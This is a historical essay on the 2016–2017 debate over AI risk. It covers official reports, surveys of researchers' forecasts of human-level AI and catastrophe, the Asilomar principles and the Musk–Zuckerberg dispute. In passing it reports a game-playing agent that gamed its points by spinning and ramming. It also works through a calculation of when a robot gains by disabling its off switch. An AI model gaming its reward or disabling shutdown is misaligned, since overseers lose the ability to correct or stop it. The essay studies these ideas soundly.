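In September, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which had grown out of the 2009 AAAI panel, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the report's panel of seventeen, which included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni. A month later the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, gave the government's view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

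| Question | One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence | National Science and Technology Council |
|---|---|---|
| Is general AI possible? | Superhuman robots are not "on the horizon or probably even possible". | It treats general AI as a future possibility and allows that machines might surpass people. |
| When might it come? | It gives no date, but finds that no "general purpose" AI exists yet. | Not "for at least decades", and "very unlikely" within 20 years. |
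| Would it be dangerous? | There is "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". | Loss of control or extinction is a "dystopian vision", and an intelligence explosion is far from certain. |
| What should people do now? | Study fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and build expertise in government. | Deal with present risks, and give some attention to long-term ones. |

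The Stanford panel's task was limited to a typical North American city up to 2030 and excluded military uses. Within those limits, its finding that there was no imminent threat was hardly controversial. But the remark about superhuman robots goes well beyond 2030, and the panel offered no argument for it. The panel may have meant only the robots in films, since the sentence begins "Unlike in the movies". If it meant superhuman machines in general, it disagreed even with most of the sceptics, who thought such machines would come eventually.

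gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a repost of a 2016 news story, includes some reactions. Stuart Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but rejected what he saw as the implication, "that there is no long-term risk". Max Tegmark said that some AI researchers considered the claim about superhuman robots too pessimistic. Etzioni defended the report and said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". His complaint was fair, but the panel had no data on whether superhuman machines are possible either.

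The White House committee was more careful, defining general AI as a future system at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It attributed its estimate that general AI was "at least decades" away to a consensus among private-sector experts, but a footnote said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years away, there was no such consensus. Legg, who worked for one of the largest private employers of AI researchers, gave even odds of general AI by 2028.

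The committee wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, fund some research on longer-term ones, and monitor progress for early warnings.

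Like the list by Amodei and colleagues, the committee's plan is attractive because people who disagree about the future can support the same work. But it settles only what kind of work to do, not how much. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely would want far more research on control than someone who thinks it is a fantasy. The plan also assumes there will be time to change course after a warning, which a fast takeoff might not allow.

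Others thought that the committee had underestimated AI. The committee had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard suspected that the committee knew AI's impact would be greater than it had suggested but did not want to alarm the public.

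### The present-harms objection

In the week of the White House report, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Kate Crawford studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had sat on the Stanford panel. Both had helped organise the workshops that led up to the White House report.

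They pointed out that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI to help make decisions about people, yet nobody had an agreed method for measuring the lasting effects. They gave several examples:

- The news organisation ProPublica had found that software used by judges to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. The company that made it disputed this, replying that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.
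- In Chicago, the police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made those people more likely to attract police attention but did not reduce crime.
- A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as people who had needed further care.

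Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They argued that thought experiments about superintelligence had dominated public debate and offered little help with such cases, though they did not call them worthless. They wanted "social-systems analysis", in which researchers from many disciplines would study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. Researchers would also ask whether anyone should build the system at all, a question engineers usually skip.

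Crawford and Calo had good evidence that AI was already doing harm and that too few people were studying it, but much less evidence that fear of superintelligence was the cause. FLI's 2015 grants were small, and some of them paid for work on nearer-term problems. Both official reports devoted far more space to present problems than to superintelligence. Crawford and Calo themselves described a more likely cause, which was that companies were fairly free to test their systems on the public without studying the effects.

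Crawford and Calo's argument about the press was stronger. A newspaper that ran another story about Musk comparing AI to summoning a demon had less room for one about parole. But present harms do not make future ones less likely, so a reader who accepts everything Crawford and Calo wrote about courts and hospitals still has to decide whether Bostrom's argument is right.

The two kinds of work also overlap. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported research on fairness, privacy and security, and the pneumonia program illustrates a problem on their list, that a system can be confidently wrong because its training data misrepresent the world. But a purely technical test might well have missed the mistake, because patients with asthma did do well in the hospital's records. Only someone who knew the rule that sent them to intensive care could have explained why.

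## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2012–2017

Both sides of the debate made claims about what AI researchers in general believed, usually on thin evidence. Max Tegmark had judged opinion from the people invited to the Puerto Rico conference, Scott Alexander had listed eminent names, and the White House committee had cited a consensus that its own footnote contradicted. Four surveys between 2012 and early 2017 were attempts to gather better evidence by asking a large number of researchers the same questions.

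*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected earlier polls, whose results depended heavily on who was asked. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than 50 years away. He also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, 35 people gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machines.

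### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" so that nobody would associate the questionnaire with one camp.

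Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50% date was much later, 2081, because a few people chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose one in the past. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 2075 median is earlier than it would have been with them included.

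The respondents came from four groups. The last column of the table gives the mean probability each group assigned to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
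| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The largest group had gone to meetings on AGI, so its members already thought general intelligence was worth pursuing. Only 29 came from the list of most-cited authors.

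This lopsided sample affected the estimates of danger far more than the dates. The other three groups put the 50% chance of HLMI at 2048 or 2050, eight to ten years later than the AGI group. The two groups that consisted mainly of working AI researchers, the Greek association and the most-cited authors, put the chance of catastrophe at 6% and 8%, compared with 18% overall. That 18% is the average probability that respondents gave to a catastrophe if HLMI is ever built, not the share of experts who expected one.

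People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it "a waste of time". The invitation to the most-cited authors also said that Bostrom would use the results in his book *Superintelligence*. To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Those three mostly expected HLMI earlier than their groups did, but three answers are too few to rule out a bias.

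Respondents also chose which kinds of research might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48%. Only months after AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest, artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, just ahead of faster hardware and large datasets.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that "the experts" thought superintelligence was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. Their own table gives reason to doubt that the field as a whole thought it was quite possibly bad.

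### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also doubted it. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Eighty replied, or 41%, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows could choose from four answers:

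- in the next 10 years, which nobody chose;
- in the next 10 to 25 years, chosen by 7.5% (6 people);
- in more than 25 years, chosen by 67.5% (54 people);
- never, chosen by 25% (20 people).

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The story spread in that form, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summed up their opinion as "Not much". It also quoted one Fellow who thought superintelligence was "not never" but probably centuries away.

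Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had also written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Etzioni's reading would imply that neither man was worried about superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

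The answer "more than 25 years" also covers very different opinions. A Fellow who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years and expects a disaster unless people prepare would choose it, and so would one who thinks superintelligence is a thousand years away and will be harmless. Their answers would be the same because the question didn't cover probabilities or outcomes.

The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) shared Bostrom's view of the dates but argued that safety research should start anyway, because making such machines safe would probably take several decades.

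Dafoe and Russell slightly overstated the opposite case. They noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or extremely bad. But that group had only 29 people, so more than half could be as few as 15, and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes far milder than extinction. They also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but people can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

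Etzioni's survey is still useful evidence about when superintelligence might arrive. Hardly any of these senior researchers expected it within 25 years, and a quarter ruled it out altogether. That counts against newspaper stories about an imminent takeover, but not against Bostrom, who had not predicted one. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell found that the two surveys had similar results.

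Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His view of the danger was less dismissive than his headline suggested. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

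### Experts and the public

Toby Walsh, who had argued that the singularity might never be near, thought that Müller and Bostrom had relied too much on AGI enthusiasts. In January and February 2017, he repeated their question about HLMI, using the same definition. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he compared three groups: 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website written by academics. He did not report a response rate. He kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. The readers found the survey through a link in an article about a poker program that had beaten top players.

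| Probability of HLMI | AI experts | Roboticists | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Respondents chose from a list of dates that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so the experts' 90% dates mean little more than "after 2100". The gap between experts and readers is much more reliable. The readers expected an even chance of HLMI more than twenty years earlier than either group of experts. They also thought more jobs were at risk of automation within two decades, an average of 36.5 of the 70 listed, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the roboticists.

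Walsh noticed that Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 was close to his readers' 2039 and far from his experts' dates. This partly supports his complaint about their sample, but the 29 most-cited authors in their survey also gave an earlier date, 2050, than his AI experts did. That group was small, so the difference might be chance.

Walsh's readers were not representative of the public, since most had a degree and they had just read about a machine's victory at poker. Still, his results show that the people who built AI were, on the whole, more cautious than interested outsiders about how fast it would advance. He did not ask anyone whether HLMI would be dangerous.

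### The survey of machine learning researchers

The most informative of the four surveys took place in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, ran it with Dafoe and two others and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or at ICML, the other main machine learning conference, and 352 (21%) responded.

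This survey sampled deep learning researchers better than the others did, but nearly four out of five people invited did not reply. The invitation was deliberately uninformative so that people's opinions would not affect whether they took part. It mentioned progress in the field and offered payment, according to Grace's *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). Three-quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question about good and bad outcomes.

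Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations, compared with 4,528 for the other group, and had spent fewer years in the field. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected HLMI, so these differences probably did little to distort the forecasts. Nobody could check whether the two groups differed in their opinions about risk.

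The definition of HLMI was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

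These dates come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, which can hide strong disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI within 45 years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, although only one of them believes that. When Grace and her co-authors asked people directly for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 1%, but a minority with very early dates pulled up the average. Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, misread the combined forecast as meaning that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years.

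Forecasts varied surprisingly widely with where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for an even chance of HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Nobody explained this gap, which is wider than the one between the forecasts of Walsh's experts and his readers. A survey's result could therefore shift by decades depending on how many of its respondents had studied in Asia.

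The researchers also forecast 32 narrower milestones. They gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop worker within about 6 years, writing a good high-school history essay within about 10, and beating the best Go players within about 18 after training on only as many games as a human champion plays. They put publishable mathematical research by machines 43 years away. One advantage of these forecasts was that many could be checked within a decade.

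AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports answers to questions relevant to the dispute about whether progress depended on ideas or on computing power. Respondents estimated how much progress AI would have made over the previous decade if computing costs had fallen only fivefold, rather than the actual twentyfold. The median answer was half as much, and it was the same for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms. So the typical respondent thought that hardware mattered a great deal, as Sutton did, but that new ideas mattered too.

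The table shows the main results of the four surveys. The 90% date in the last column is the median answer from respondents asked for a year, because the combined forecast was reported mainly for the two earlier points.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni | Walsh (AI experts) | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2012–2013 | March 2016 | Early 2017 | May–June 2016 |
| Respondents | 170, in four groups | 80 AAAI Fellows | 200 conference authors | 352 conference authors |
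| Response rate | 31% | 41% | Not reported | 21% |
| What they forecast | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | Superintelligence | Same as Müller and Bostrom | Machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| 10% chance | 2022 | Not asked | 2035 | 2025 |
| 50% chance | 2040 | Not asked; 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% "never" | 2061 | 2061 |
| 90% chance | 2075 | Not asked | 2109 | 2116 |
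| Extremely bad outcome | 18% (mean) | Not asked | Not asked | 5% (median) |

Grace and colleagues saw the match with Walsh's dates as a sign that their results held for AI researchers outside machine learning, and called his question "almost identical" to theirs. But Walsh had asked about a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person, which should arrive well before the one they had asked about, which does every task better and more cheaply than anyone. If two groups give the same date for both machines, either the groups differ or people do not pay much attention to definitions.

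### "All tasks" and "all jobs"

Grace and her co-authors had designed their survey to test this. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

The combined forecasts put full automation of labour later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with an even chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. But full automation cannot come later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

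There was a second difference in wording. Half of each group gave the number of years until a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability after a certain number of years. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, published the median answers to all four versions:

| Question | All tasks (HLMI) | All jobs (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
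| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% |

The two halves of the "all tasks" group gave inconsistent answers. In one half, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, which means half of them put the chance at 50% or more. The median answer to "how likely is HLMI within 40 years?" should then also have been 50%, but it was 30%. People were randomly assigned to the two versions of the question, so a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap.

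The gap between answers about tasks and answers about jobs is far larger. For a date 20 years ahead, the median probability was a thousand times higher with one wording than with the other. For a date 40 to 50 years ahead, the four versions of the question gave 50%, 30%, 10% and 3% for nearly the same event. A journalist could have used real figures from the survey to report either that AI researchers thought human-level AI was as likely as not by the 2050s or that they thought it very unlikely.

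The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that people in the "all jobs" group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a particularly difficult job in mind when they reached the question about full automation, whereas people in the other group could answer from a general impression of "every task". The survey cannot separate the effects of question order and wording, because the two always varied together.

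Respondents were still inconsistent when they thought about specific jobs. Their median estimate for an even chance of automating that last, hardest job was 100 years, but for all jobs it was 90, even though automating all jobs includes automating that one.

The same effect may have influenced Walsh's survey. His respondents sorted 70 occupations by their risk of automation before they gave dates for HLMI, which might have made the experts more cautious. But his readers sorted the same list and still gave 2039, so the order of the questions cannot fully explain the experts' caution.

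Grace and colleagues averaged the answers from two question formats, one asking for years and the other for probabilities, because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They published the task and job forecasts separately and put both in the paper's opening summary. Reporting both was honest, but it leaves no single date for what the field believed. The respondents did not realise how far apart they were, as more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. A third had thought about the question only a little or very little.

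Müller and Bostrom had aimed to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions". Grace and colleagues were more hopeful. They acknowledged a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but pointed out that long-run progress in many technologies is fairly regular and that averaging many forecasts usually improves them. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that a question's wording produces in everyone.

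### Were the experts worried?

The questions about danger produced more consistent results than those about dates, partly because respondents had to give opinions rather than years. Grace and her co-authors asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because medians, unlike means, need not sum to 100%.

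The 5% is a median, while Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. The gap between the surveys may come partly from this difference and partly from Müller and Bostrom's inclusion of people who attended AGI conferences.

Grace thought it notable when scientists give a 5% chance to outcomes near human extinction from their own field's work, though she allowed that people might be misusing small probabilities. Respondents may also feel obliged to give extinction some probability because the survey asks about it. Still, a researcher who considered the idea pure fantasy could have entered zero, and the typical respondent did not.

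Few respondents expected a sudden takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Yet 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and another 21% gave it about an even chance. Slate Star Codex found the two results hard to reconcile. But the second question was about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, which could happen without machines becoming vastly better than people at everything.

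The survey also included a short argument by Russell, based on the difficulty of specifying human values and on instrumental goals. Respondents judged the argument in three ways:

- **Is the problem real?** 11% said it was not a real problem and 19% that it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% more important than that, and 5% among the most important problems in the field.
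- **Is it worth working on now?** 63% thought such work less valuable than work on other problems in AI, 28% thought it equally valuable, and about 8% more valuable.
- **Is it hard?** 42% thought it as hard as other problems in the field, 33% harder and 26% easier.

In response to a separate question, 48% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time, and about one in nine said less. The definition of safety research covered extinction risks, but also making machine learning easier to interpret, checking software mathematically and public policy. It was broad enough that someone who worried only about unreliable self-driving cars could have asked for more.

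Grace concluded that there was "broad support" among machine learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, but her figures show stronger support for the premises than for the conclusions. Seventy per cent accepted that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but almost two-thirds thought that other work was more valuable at the time, and both answers are consistent with Ng's view.

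"Experts are worried" is therefore true only in a weak sense. The typical machine learning researcher in 2016 saw a small but real chance of catastrophe and accepted that giving machines the right goals was a genuine problem. Only a minority thought the problem urgent or expected a disaster, and researchers generally considered good outcomes much more likely than bad ones.

"Experts are not worried" fails in a similar way. Nearly half of the researchers wanted more safety research, and the median estimate of the chance of something as bad as extinction was 5%. The claim does fit the researchers' view of the near future and the 30% who did not think Russell's problem was important. The headline was also based on a survey that did not cover danger.

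It is unknown how well these answers represent the four in five researchers who did not reply. If none of them wanted more safety research, the share of all 1,634 researchers who did would be about 10%, compared with 48% of those who replied. If all of them wanted more, it would be about 89%. Both extremes are unlikely because the invitation revealed little about the survey, but the 48% figure could easily be off by a few points, enough to put the true share above one half.

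## Agreed principles and new criticism of deep learning, 2017

The surveys had collected individual researchers' opinions. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked a large group of researchers, including sceptics, to agree on a text that mentioned superintelligence by name.

### The Asilomar meeting

FLI held the meeting at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. It ran from 5 to 8 January, right after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists nearly 160 participants, about twice as many as FLI had brought to Puerto Rico in 2015. LeCun and Bengio, who had missed Puerto Rico, both came. Ng, Etzioni, Walsh, Sutton, Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Sutskever also attended, as did both Musk and Larry Page. Crawford and Calo, who had recently argued that fears about the future were a distraction, both spoke. *Participants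 & Attendees* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) also lists a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a United Nations official who had worked on chemical weapons.

The organisers again gave one session to whether and when human-level AI would come and another to what would happen if it did. In the second, a panel of nine that included Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Hassabis was asked whether superintelligence was possible. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reported that everyone said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a knowing laugh. The near-unanimity is not very surprising, because most of the sceptics also thought superintelligence was possible and disputed other claims about it.

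Scott Alexander, who attended, called the meeting partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) retells a story from one of the talks about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly doing the same. Alexander thought the meeting had convinced everyone that everyone else considered such research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

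He also described a technical idea that interested researchers there. A learning program normally tries to maximise its reward, but it could instead treat the reward as evidence about what people want, while remaining uncertain about what that is. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case is true and stops only a bad plan, the expected value is 6 points. The robot therefore has a reason to let the owner switch it off, which a robot certain of its goal does not have.

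The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner presses the switch at random half the time, the robot expects only 1 point from leaving the switch alone, so it would do better to disable it. According to Alexander, the technical people thought the idea possible but said it would mean rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up. He took this as support for Bostrom's view that researchers need to find such remedies early, while they can still build them into the field.

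### Twenty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began drafting the principles before the meeting. Its staff collected reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the opinions in them and looked for overlaps. They then surveyed the participants and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, added new principles and sometimes produced several rival versions of a principle. FLI then polled all the participants on every version. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

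Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes". A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the discussion at his table, but Alexander heard that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

Five of the principles are about how to conduct and fund research, and thirteen are about ethics and values, including privacy, legal responsibility and autonomous weapons. The last five deal with longer-term issues. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives their wording:

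- **Capability Caution (19).** Since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- **Importance (20).** Advanced AI might bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources".
- **Risks (21).** Risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
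- **Recursive Self-Improvement (22).** Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
- **Common Good (23).** Anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and to benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

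The 2015 open letter left out the words "superintelligence" and "extinction". By 2017, respectable researchers had become willing to put their names to a text about existential risk and self-improving machines, and the group that accepted it included many of the field's leaders.

The researchers' beliefs changed less than their agreement on the principles suggested. FLI applied the 90% threshold to each principle separately, so the average participant could have rejected as many as 2.3 of the 23. The threshold also favoured wording that people could interpret in their own way. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed, and agreed with the Capability Caution principle because he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.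 Roman Yampolskiy, who had answered Walsh's arguments against the singularity, endorsed the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and wanted researchers to assume that AI would become "maximally capable".

### What a signature meant

FLI invited people to sign the principles to "demonstrate your support", and attached no duties, deadlines or penalties to signing. Under Principle 5, for example, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI were both at Asilomar, but the principle does not specify what either should do if the other pulls ahead.

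Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed the principles because he thought FLI had usefully combined several earlier sets. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said the word "commensurate" in the principle on risks was a difficulty. His example was a catastrophe that would affect everyone but has a probability of 0.000001%. If it would kill all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, fewer than many ordinary hazards take. If the calculation includes everyone who might be born later, the loss can be enormous. The principle does not specify which figure to use, so Ng and Bostrom could both follow it and spend very different amounts.

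Lin also doubted that AI researchers could enforce a code of ethics as doctors and lawyers do, because anyone who can write code can enter the field. He thought principles were much better than nothing but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* makes the related objection that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities.

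More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to CSER (2017), and the total later reached 5,720. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96* (2023) counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers among them, fewer than a third, and 3,923 others. California had already endorsed the principles unanimously in August 2018, according to Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but it did so through a resolution, which creates no legal duties.

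### Musk and Zuckerberg

Most of the public knew the debate as a quarrel between two billionaires, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It began in private on 19 November 2014, when Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. LeCun and others from Facebook tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. LeCun recalled to Metz that Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

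In the spring of 2016 Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's fears hysterical and told a conference of Facebook developers to "choose hope over fear". Musk's answer, printed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was fairly mild. He cited a recent Microsoft chatbot as an example of how quickly AI could turn "incredibly negative". Microsoft had withdrawn the chatbot within a day because it was posting racist messages.

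In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Zuckerberg responded later that month in a live video, calling such talk "pretty irresponsible" and saying he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought panic could deprive the public of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

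Neither man had engaged with the other's argument. Zuckerberg's warning about lost benefits was an argument against slowing AI down, which most advocates of safety research were not asking for. Musk replied with a comment about Zuckerberg himself. Metz described a much better illustration of the problem, from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI had trained a program to earn as many points as possible in a boat-racing game, and the program did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats.

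Most researchers who commented declined to side with either man. Hassabis thought both views were extreme. He said the threat had not arrived, and researchers should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the coming decades. Etzioni was closer to Zuckerberg. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, he said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues does not support him, since more than a third of the machine learning researchers who answered thought work on Russell's version of the problem was at least as valuable as other work in AI.

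Zuckerberg became a little less optimistic. In April 2018 he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and that this would be a central question for the next decade.

### Brooks's seven errors

Between September 2017 and January 2018, three critics made more substantial arguments: Rodney Brooks, François Chollet of Google and Gary Marcus. None of them is on Conn's list of people at Asilomar.

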